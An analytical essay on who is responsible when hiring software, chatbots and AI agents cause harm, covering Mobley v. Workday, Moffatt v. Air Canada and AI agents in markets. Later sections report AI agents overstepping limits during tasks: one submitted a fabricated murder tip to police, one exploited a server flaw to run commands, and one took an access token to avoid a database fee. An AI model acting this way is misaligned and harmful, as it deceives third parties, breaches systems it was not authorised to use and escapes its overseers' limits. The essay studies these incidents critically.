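Job applicants often can't tell whether a recruiter, an employer's fixed rule or a vendor's program turned them down. The leading test case on who is responsible for such rejections is *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination lawsuit against an American company that sells personnel software to businesses. The judge has let the case proceed because the software allegedly took part in hiring decisions. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

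### Mobley's claim

Derek Mobley is an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another time, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He alleges that the tools learned from biased data and that personality tests on the platform put people with depression at a disadvantage.

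Judge Rita Lin had to assume that these allegations were true and decide whether they amounted to a legal claim (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Workday argued that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it was neither. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and other courts had held that a company can become an employer's agent by taking over something employers traditionally do. Rejecting applicants is one such task, and Mobley alleges that Workday's customers delegated it to Workday's software.

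Lin contrasted these tools with spreadsheets and email. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty, neither the company that sold the spreadsheet nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is the employer's agent. Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

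Lin's ruling sounds like Kasirzadeh's claim that algorithms are participants, but its test is narrower. The spreadsheet and the email service are also difference-makers, but the ruling depends on where the criterion comes from. The spreadsheet applies a rule the employer chose, while the screening tool allegedly contributes a judgement that nobody at the employer has made. This distinction gives the word "participant" a definite use, because a company's liability depends on whether its tool is one, though it doesn't make the tool a social agent.

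The agent in the ruling is the company, Workday. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and Workday allegedly did so by supplying the tools. The order once contrasts an "automated agent" with a live human one, but the program is not a defendant. Lin argued that an employer cannot get around the law by giving the work to a machine. In an earlier case, an appeals court held a pension administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. If Workday were right, Lin reasoned, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

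At the hearing, Lin also asked about a vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers who did not know about this would not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor either, it seemed nobody would be liable.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday itself had discriminated on purpose, because Mobley had alleged nothing to show that it intended to discriminate. The surviving claims concern *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intends it. To win, Mobley must show a significant disparity, identify the practice and prove that it caused the disparity.

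### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin allowed other people to join the age claim. The District Court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. This preliminary step had a low standard of proof, and its only consequence was that people would receive notice of the case.

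Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone marked "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if a recruiter made the final decision. Workday also warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin replied that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

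Applicants who want the court to stop the practice do not have to show that they were qualified or would otherwise have got the job. Their alleged injury is having to compete on "unequal footing". This is close to a relational idea of harm, since a person who would have lost anyway can still object to the terms of the contest. A distributive theorist could describe the same injury as an unfair share of chances, so the ruling does not support one theory over the other. Applicants who want money may still have to prove they were qualified.

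Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the March ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had allowed claims under California law, which makes Workday answerable for its own conduct whether or not its customers are liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, quote her phrase "an actor (Workday, through its algorithmic decision-making tools)". Here the company is the actor and the software is its means of acting.

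On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people, and that employers decide whom to reject. Most awkwardly for the applicants, it says they describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. If this is right, something other than the AI probably explains many of the rejections, though the features could still have made matters worse. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

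### The airline and its chatbot

Air Canada tried a different defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim that a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow reductions after the trip. Air Canada refused to give Moffatt the reduction.

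Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He found Air Canada negligent and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$650, plus interest and fees.

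Rivers played down the chatbot's independence, while Lin stressed that Workday's tools allegedly took part in decisions, but both descriptions made it harder for a company to avoid responsibility. Moffatt's case was easier because one company ran the chatbot, published the policy and kept the money. In hiring, the vendor and the employer can each point to the other's role, since the vendor supplies the score and the employer makes the decision.

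### Rejections that add up

Mobley's hundred rejections raise a problem that would exist even if no employer discriminated. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to three employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers use unrelated methods, their mistakes are independent, but if they share a tool, they all make the same mistakes.

| Employers that wrongly reject the applicant | Unrelated methods | Shared tool |
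|---|---|---|
| None | 512 people | 800 people |
| One | 384 people | 0 |
| Two | 96 people | 0 |
| All three | 8 people | 200 people |

Whether the employers share one tool or use separate ones, each makes 200 wrongful rejections, for a total of 600. If the error rate is 20% in every racial and age group, each employer also passes a test that compares error rates across those groups. But with the shared tool, 200 people are rejected by every employer instead of 8, and an auditor who checks one employer at a time will not see this difference.

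In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not necessarily a serious wrong. If one manager rejects a CV because of its typeface, the applicant can apply elsewhere. But when the same arbitrary rule governs a large part of the job market, the people it excludes have few other places to apply, and they may not share any trait that discrimination law recognises. As one remedy, Creel and Hellman consider adding some randomness so that the same people are not rejected every time.

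Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared tool can hurt employers too, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. For example, two firms, choosing in random order, might each hire one person from a pool with one outstanding candidate and many ordinary ones. Each firm's own recruiters would spot the outstanding candidate 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's, and the tool would spot her 80% of the time. If both firms rely on their recruiters, she goes unhired only when both miss her, so one of them hires her 84% of the time. If both use the tool, they make the same mistakes, and the figure falls to 80%.

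Each firm does better with the tool, whichever method its rival uses. If the rival uses recruiters, the firm gets the candidate 42% of the time with recruiters and 56% with the tool. If the rival uses the tool, the firm gets her 36% of the time with recruiters and 40% with the tool. So both firms adopt it, and each ends up with 40% instead of the 42% it had when both used recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan do not claim this always happens, and a sufficiently accurate tool would leave both firms better off.

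Counting each applicant's rejections across all employers would reveal the 200 people, so part of the problem, as in the loan case, is that the audit's scope is too small. The harm is also relational because applicants, like California's farmworkers after the tomato harvester, have fewer employers to turn to. A shared tool can therefore give employers more power even if none of them sought it.

The parties dispute whether Workday's software is one tool in this sense. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. The records that might settle the matter are hard to get. In May 2026 the court held that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because its contracts make the customers the owners (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Workday's own bias tests also stayed secret, because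 its lawyers had curated the data. Workday now points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained doesn't include it.

### Performing for a robot

Narayanan argues that automated screening can wrong applicants even when it produces no disparity between groups. Some employers make candidates record answers for an AI to assess, or play a game that measures how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Journalists who tested one video tool found that digitally adding a bookshelf to the background sharply raised a candidate's score. Vendors advertise audits for bias, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers check whether its product predicts job performance. Narayanan objects mainly that candidates are "demeaned" when their prospects depend on working out what will earn a high score from a machine.

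Companies use these methods mostly to fill shop and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them, so the indignity falls on people with lower incomes. As in Amsterdam, a fairness metric doesn't capture this because it leaves out the people who never face the system.

Hiring software seems to demean people when it makes them perform a pointless task for an employer that hasn't checked whether it works, and gives them nobody to argue with. So the argument is strongest against the balloon games and weaker against Candidate Skills Match, which at least compares an application with the job. Automation alone can't be what demeans people, since a typist who takes a machine-marked typing test has little to complain about, and an interviewer who hires on a hunch about someone's handshake is no more respectful than the balloon games. Narayanan concedes that ordinary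 interviews also predict performance poorly.

### A moral agent without a mind

Some philosophers have argued that a program can be a moral agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders define an agent by three abilities: it responds to its surroundings, it can change its own state without outside prompting, and it can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause good or harm, even if it has no feelings, intentions or free will. A screening tool that keeps learning from employers' choices might qualify, but a spreadsheet would not.

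Floridi and Sanders separate accountability, by which they mean being the source of some good or harm, from responsibility, which brings praise and blame. In their view, a program can be accountable for harm without being responsible for it, so people should correct or remove a harmful program rather than blame it.

Deborah Johnson takes the opposing side in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). Johnson argues that acting requires an intention, and computers have none of their own. But they aren't neutral, because designers build purposes into them and users add theirs. Johnson therefore calls them "moral entities". We have to consider them to understand or judge what happened, but we hold the people responsible.

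The view that an agent needs no mind has persisted since chatbots arrived. In *AI as Agency without Intelligence* (2025), Floridi argues that AI is a new form of agency, not a new form of intelligence. On this view, a program that writes a courteous rejection letter is an agent even though it understands nothing in the letter.

For hiring, the disagreement is mostly about words, since neither side would punish the software. Floridi and Sanders are right that we shouldn't have to find a culprit before fixing a harmful tool. But disparate-impact law already allows this by making a company liable for a practice whose effects nobody intended. Carmakers recall cars with faulty brakes without calling the brakes moral agents. Johnson's terms are safer, because most people who hear "moral agent" will assume it means someone to blame.

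### When the software takes the blame

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe how companies might exploit that assumption in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). People launder their agency when they hand a task to a technology or process and let it stop others from demanding an explanation of the results. The paper's examples include schools that use algorithms to evaluate teachers. Depriving people of an explanation they are owed is a wrong in addition to any harm the algorithm does.

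On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, October 2026). Companies are legal persons without having minds, so a program's lack of a mind doesn't rule out personhood. But a company has its own money, and a court can give orders to its directors. If the law had treated Air Canada's chatbot as a separate person, Moffatt would have won a claim against a defendant with no money. A legislature could require owners to fund or insure such a program, but holding the owners liable would be simpler.

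The objection is convincing against giving software legal personhood, but less convincing against calling it an actor at all. In Mobley's case, alleging that the software took part in decisions exposed Workday to liability it might otherwise have avoided. Workday's defence is that its product did not decide anything, so a company can also escape blame by calling its software a mere tool. Some legislators have tried to stop employers from blaming software. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

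### Young's four questions

In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, Young kept the ordinary idea of liability for wrongs that can be traced to a wrongdoer. For structural injustice, she added a forward-looking responsibility, which requires everyone whose actions contribute to the process to work with others to change it. One person's share does not reduce anyone else's. Young thus rejected the assumption that helps laundering most, that responsibility is a fixed amount and people lose whatever share the software takes on. Software can be part of the process without taking on any forward-looking responsibility, because it cannot join with others to reform anything.

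Since nobody can work on every injustice, Young proposed four considerations for deciding who should do what: power to change the process, privilege gained from it, interest in changing it, and the ability to act collectively through existing groups.

Workday has the most obvious power. By its own account, more than 11,500 organisations use its software, so a change to a common feature could reach far more applicants than any one employer's reforms. It also profits from selling the software. These are reasons for Workday to let outsiders test whether its features repeatedly reject the same people, whatever the court decides about liability. Its lawyers may advise against this, because the results could help the people suing it. The threat of liability can therefore discourage a company from acting on the responsibility Young describes, although she meant the two to work together.

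Employers have power too, since they can switch features off, and they benefit when software spares them from reading thousands of applications. Their most useful asset may be their combined applicant data. The court could not make Workday hand over this data because its customers own it, but a group of large customers could agree to pool their records, with privacy safeguards, and look for people whom all of them reject. No employer could identify these people alone, and an industry association could organise the effort.

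The rejected applicants have the strongest interest in change but very little power, and they can learn almost nothing from a single rejection. Young thought that victims share responsibility for changing the structures that harm them. This can sound harsh, but it is more reasonable as a claim about what they can do together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Law360 reports that the charitable arm of AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, supported them in court. Acting through others also has risks. In January 2026 Lin said the evidence indicated that the applicants' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

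Regulators could demand records that applicants can't get, but their willingness depends on politics. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* reports that the agency has since given such cases lower priority. Young's considerations imply that it should use its power to demand records.

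The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a further difficulty in her foreword to Young's book. If people never deserve blame for neglecting a forward-looking responsibility, they can neglect it every year and begin the next with a clean record. Her objection seems right. A vendor that learns its tool is shutting people out and does nothing for five years deserves blame for those years, even if it deserved none at the start.

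Young's account also leaves some of the most important questions here open. It cannot determine whether Workday's features harmed Mobley or whether the company owes him money, because those questions depend on evidence and law. It does not rank the four considerations, so the vendor and the employers can each insist that the other should act first. It also does not settle what they should do about the 200 people in the table. Replacing the shared tool with three unrelated methods would leave only 8 people with nothing, but 288 others who had never faced a wrongful rejection would now face at least one.

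## AI agents that write, bargain and act for people

The hiring tools in Mobley's case score people who have applied for a job. An *AI agent* is a language-model system that takes actions for a user, such as sending messages, filling in forms or buying things. It can contact people who never applied for anything and don't know they are dealing with software.

### A false tip about a murder

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. According to Lund's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" around a street named on the page, and it asked the police to get in touch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model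 Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the page gave no description of a perpetrator. The model also left the name and contact fields empty, so the police had no way to reply.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude sent an unrequested false tip during an automated Anthropic test. The test involved "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. Even so, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should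 not have.

An AI model sent Philadelphia police a fake murder tip, but the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. An audit of benefits and burdens would find almost nothing, since no detective followed a false lead and no innocent person was questioned. The police still objected to "an AI system presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person" who knew about a homicide, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

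Their objection concerns the relation between investigators and witnesses. Detectives have to take strangers seriously before they can check what they say, and they can do so because most people who claim to have seen something believe they did. The model's message was presented as a witness's account, although nobody had witnessed what it described. The police also mentioned grieving families, who have reason to expect that nobody will use a relative's killing as practice material. If such messages became common, the police would probably trust anonymous tips less, which could harm future witnesses, especially those who need anonymity because they fear the killer.

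A distributive theorist can reply that a false tip imposes a burden, namely the risk of wasted hours or misplaced suspicion. This explains why a million false tips would be serious better than it explains what was wrong with one tip that a filter caught. If the model had typed the word "test" into the form, the entry would have required as much filtering, but nobody could have complained that the model had posed as a witness.

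The city also objected to how long the company took to report the tip, a delay police called "unacceptable". Most of the delay was the 72 days between the model sending the tip and Anthropic discovering it on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. Until then, the city's records contained a false statement that only Anthropic could trace. Philadelphia had not agreed to take part in the test, but it depended on the company to look for the problem and report it.

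### Social agency in degrees

The model was clearly a difference-maker, since there would have been no tip without it. Whether it was also a social agent is less obvious. *Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) argues that some AI systems are social agents. On their account, such systems respond to norms and institutions, and can change people's place in hierarchies.

Symons and Abumusab reject what they call the threshold model, on which something either has everything agency requires or is not an agent at all. Their empirical reason is that agency has several dimensions, and a system can have much of one and little of another. Their methodological reason is that arguing over where to put the threshold leaves philosophers less time to consider what a system does to people. A threshold based on the minds of human adults could also exclude children, who plainly take part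 in social life. Symons and Abumusab don't want to leave the matter to common sense either, because chatbots already fool people into taking them for humans, and companies have a commercial reason to make products that do this better.

Treating agency as a matter of degree helps to explain the false tip. The model followed several norms for writing to the police by being polite and tentative, naming a place and offering further help. But it broke the most important norm, which is to report seeing something only if you saw it. A yes-or-no test of agency would hide this combination. The combination also makes the message troubling, because most people would recognise a garbled message as junk but would find it harder to dismiss a false one that follows the other norms.

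Symons and Abumusab also claim that harm to relationships and institutions does not always reduce to distributive harm. One of their examples is CarynAI, a chatbot that the Snapchat influencer Caryn Marjorie trained on recordings of herself and sold as a "virtual girlfriend" for a dollar a minute. It had about 1,000 customers in May 2023. Symons and Abumusab argue that its spread could damage the institutions of friendship and courtship even if every customer understood the product, consented to it and enjoyed it. Another is Duet, a Google assistant that was due to attend meetings in its user's place, deliver talking points and take notes. Each user might save time, but there is no meeting if everyone sends an assistant.

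They admit that few people may mourn the business meeting, which is a difficulty for them. Institutions change all the time, often for the better, so damage to one is not in itself an injustice. Relational equality offers a narrower test. Suppose managers send their AI assistants to meetings while junior staff have to attend in person. The juniors explain their problems to a program, and the managers read a summary whenever it suits them. Hours and pay might stay the same, but the juniors have lost the chance to argue with the people who decide, and only the managers can choose whether to attend.

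### Agency as something people attribute

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle think that degrees of agency are as misguided as a threshold. They see agency as a status that people give to others in particular situations, not something that a person or a program has inside in any amount. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured" and studied how language expresses it. Some languages, such as Samoan, use a special ending or particle to mark whoever acts on something else, so a speaker's grammar can give researchers clues to whom the speaker regards as an agent. English speakers, by contrast, can easily leave the doer out. People also disagree about whether machines are agents. In their answers to a questionnaire after a 2024 experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff, some participants treated chatbots as agents and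 others did not.

Timaite and Castelle criticise Symons and Abumusab, arguing that they still treat agency as a property of an individual system, even though they describe it as having many dimensions and depending on context. Their practical worry is that companies can pass the blame to models that the public believes act on their own, which resembles agency laundering.

The worry is reasonable, and Air Canada's defence of its chatbot supports it, but it fits the Philadelphia case less well. Anthropic's report describes each kind of misbehaviour as something Claude did, yet the police complained to the company, which shut down the test and added a check to later ones. People can evidently describe a program as acting and still know which company is responsible for it. But nobody was hurt, and Anthropic had come forward itself. A company facing a large damages claim would have a stronger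 motive to talk about what its agent chose to do.

A harder problem for the view that agency is only attribution is that attributions can be mistaken. If the tip had got past the filter, a detective might have pictured a nervous neighbour who remembered an evening in a certain street. The detective would have been wrong because of facts about the sender, whatever anyone believed. Engineers who want to prevent the next false tip also need to know which instructions the model follows and what it does when those instructions don't cover a case, and the answers don't depend on who is observing.

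Timaite and Castelle can answer that these are facts about behaviour, and that nobody needs the word "agency" to state them. This is a good answer, but it leaves little disagreement between them and their opponents. Researchers can measure how reliably a system follows a norm, which is most of what Symons and Abumusab need. They can separately study when people treat the system as someone, as Timaite and Castelle want. Both matter for justice, because the model's behaviour produced the message, but the message could only have deceived a detective who attributed it to a person.

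A 2026 proposal would instead treat AI as a "societal actor" because of its function. This is practical because regulators could set requirements without first settling whether AI has a mind. If a program answers a benefits helpline, for example, a regulator can require it to give callers correct information and tell them how to appeal, as it would require of a clerk. But a function only determines what a role requires, and someone must still have created the role. In Philadelphia, the model had no function because nobody had appointed it to give evidence, yet it acted as if it had a place in the investigation, and that was the problem.

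### Do the newer systems really act?

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025), the philosophers Paul Formosa, Inês Hipólito and Thomas Montefiore argued that the AI systems of the time lacked genuine agency. They said that these systems work within the rigid limits of objectives people programmed into them, cannot authentically shape how they engage with the world, and lack the critical self-reflection needed for autonomy. They left open whether later systems might have a limited form of moral agency, even without consciousness.

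Events have weakened the first reason, because "rigid" is the wrong word for a system that works around its limits. Bot Mutiny describes how another model, Claude Mythos Preview, could not reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file on request. It used the script to get the script's own code, found a flaw in it, and used the flaw to run commands on the server. Someone had assigned the model the analysis, but not this way of completing it. Anthropic calls such behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

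Formosa and his colleagues could reply that the model found its own means but pursued only the end set by the task. That is true as far as the report shows, though many human employees also pursue ends that someone else has set. The other two reasons are harder to test. Models can write criticisms of their own plans, but whether that counts as critical self-reflection depends on how the term is defined. The false tip is some evidence for the philosophers' side, because a person who had thought for a moment about who reads a form about a murder would not have sent it.

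The question of justice depends little on whether the model has genuine agency. An uninvited party was running commands on the university's server, and the university was owed an explanation either way. Agency does matter to whether anyone could sensibly blame the model itself, and on that point the three philosophers' caution still seems right.

In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a statistics project for one of the company's researchers when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Other users presumably pay, so this was unfair to them. Giving everyone an equally resourceful agent would remove that unfairness, but only because nobody would pay, and the agency would have to find the money elsewhere. The incident raises the general question of what equal access to good agents would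 fix and what it would leave unchanged.

### Bargaining with a better or worse agent

The false tip and the other incidents took place on real websites, but the evidence described here about agents that trade for people comes from experiments in which researchers gave models instructions on behalf of invented users. Such experiments can show how models behave, but not how shops, landlords or customers would adapt once large sums were at stake.

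In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had pairs of AI agents bargain over 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Some budgets were below the wholesale cost, so the right result was no deal. Agents differed considerably in what they got for their users. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest overall, while the older GPT-3.5 earned the least as a seller and spent the most as a buyer. Some agents also made clear mistakes, such as agreeing to a price above the buyer's budget.

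All of these models are now old, and better ones may make fewer such mistakes. That would not remove the inequality between agents, which depends on how one side's agent compares with the other's. A large retailer can pay for the best model and test it on thousands of negotiations, while its customer may be using whatever came free with a phone.

Equal access to good agents would fix that part, but an invented example shows what would remain. Two people each own a car that a dealer can resell for £10,000. The first can wait for a private buyer who will pay £8,000. The second needs money this week, and the only other offer is £4,000 from a scrapyard. In the standard economic model of bargaining, two equally skilled parties split the gain from a deal, which is the difference between the dealer's £10,000 and the owner's other offer.

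| | Owner who can wait | Owner who needs money now |
|---|---|---|
| Other offer | £8,000 | £4,000 |
| Gain to be divided | £2,000 | £6,000 |
| Price if the dealer's better agent wins 60% of the gain | £8,800 | £6,400 |
| Price if both agents are equally good | £9,000 | £7,000 |

A good agent is worth £200 to the first owner and £600 to the second, so equal access gives more help to the owner who needs it more. But the second owner still gets £2,000 less for the same car, with the same agent, because the agent can't create a second buyer or postpone the rent. It may even make things worse if it reveals to the dealer's agent that its user is in a hurry, which a proud or practised human seller would conceal.

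This difference in price is a matter of distribution, but it arises because the second owner depends on this dealer. Having another buyer in town would help that owner more than having a better agent.

### Which offers the agents take

Bargaining skill matters only if the other side's agent considers the offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, studies this in a simulated market. Customers' agents received requests for things such as a particular meal or a home repair. They searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, compared proposals and paid. The experiments used up to 100 customers and 300 businesses.

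When the search gave the agents an ideal set of businesses to choose from, the best models got customers close to the best possible result. They did worse as the market grew. Every model was strongly biased towards the first proposal it received, so answering quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer.

Suppose one plumber has an agent that replies within a second, while another replies between jobs, usually with a lower price. If the customer's agent takes the first acceptable offer, the second plumber loses the work without anyone judging her worse. Giving her an instant agent too would stop her from losing for that reason. But if every plumber replied at once, tiny differences in speed would decide who got the job, and a customer's agent that ignored quality before would still ignore it. It would help more to require customers' agents to wait an hour and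 then compare all the offers, a rule that the marketplace's owner could make but neither plumber could.

Style can matter as well as speed. For *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues collected human-written product descriptions, scientific paper abstracts and film plot summaries. They had language models write a rival version of each, then asked models to choose between the two products, papers or films. With products, GPT-4 picked the item with the GPT-4 description about nine times in ten, while a small group of human judges picked it a little more than a third of the time. With papers and films, the human judges also tended to prefer the machine-written versions, but less than the models did.

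The result for papers and films suggests that the machine-written text was sometimes better, so not every choice in its favour was prejudiced. The result for products is harder to explain that way, since the people who would use the products mostly preferred the human-written description. The study used few human judges and models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may not have the same preference to the same degree.

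If the preference persists, it will create what Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". Sellers and job applicants would have to pay for a good model to get past the other side's model. Free access would remove the tax, but applicants would still be at a disadvantage if they used their own words. A man who writes his own letter about why he left his last job would do worse than one who lets a model write it, even if his letter is true and the employer would have liked it. Employers would also learn less about applicants from letters that models had polished for other models.

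### One agent each, or one for everybody

People who share something need their agents to cooperate, and in these cases more agents can be worse than fewer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and Namchittai, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent, working as a team, with having a single agent coordinate for everyone. It tested five leading models in 77 scenarios, which included sharing a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, placing a group order, and trying to get code into a software release before a cutoff.

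The teams produced worse results for the group in all four settings. When the agents could not communicate, they failed completely in two of them. They did better when they could exchange messages, but the effort of coordinating still left them well behind the single agent. The release setting has only three of the 77 scenarios, so there is less evidence for it than for the other three.

More equal access can't fix this, because each user already had an agent. Equal access might even contribute to the problem if everyone uses the same agent. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to choose where to send their requests after reading the same record. A group could complete up to eight jobs. The agents in a group saw either the same arbitrary number, different numbers or no number. Groups running the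 model Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs with the same number, 7.25 with different numbers and 6.00 with no number. For Gemini, the averages were 5.50, 7.25 and 5.04. The numbers made no difference to Haiku, which chose the same option every time.

Each option received nearly the same total share of requests with the common number as with the different ones, but the choices were spread differently within each group. In an invented example of why this matters, nine people need to be served at two counters, one with room for six and the other for three. Each person's agent picks the larger counter two thirds of the time.

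If the agents all copy one another, everyone goes to the larger counter two thirds of the time and six people are served. Otherwise everyone goes to the smaller one and three are served, for an average of five. If each agent picks independently, the average rises to about 7.9, because the split is rarely so uneven. If someone sends six people to the larger counter and three to the smaller, all nine are served. In every case the larger counter gets two thirds of the requests on average. The damage comes from everybody relying on the same judgement, as with employers that share a screening tool.

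Random numbers are an easy remedy, but Paliskara and Namchittai show that a coordinator is a better one if the aim is to serve as many people as possible. A personal agent resembles an advocate, who is supposed to press one person's case, whereas a coordinator resembles an official, who has to weigh everyone's case and can decide against any of them. Somebody still has to decide what the coordinator should aim at, because the average result can be good even if the same patient always gets the worst appointments.

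At a clinic, whoever runs the calendar would probably choose the coordinating agent's aim, which might be to fill every slot, to see the sickest patients first or to keep the doctors from working late. Patients with their own agents could at least object through them, however badly those agents coordinated, but patients who share the clinic's agent need another way to object. The simplest is a receptionist with the authority to move an appointment.

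If every patient has a personal agent, that receptionist could become harder to reach. Agents can call about cancellations again and again, which would give the clinic good reason to let software answer the phone. None of these experiments tested this prediction. If it is right, the change would hurt patients whose symptoms got worse overnight and who want to explain that to a human being, even if their agents are as good as anyone else's.
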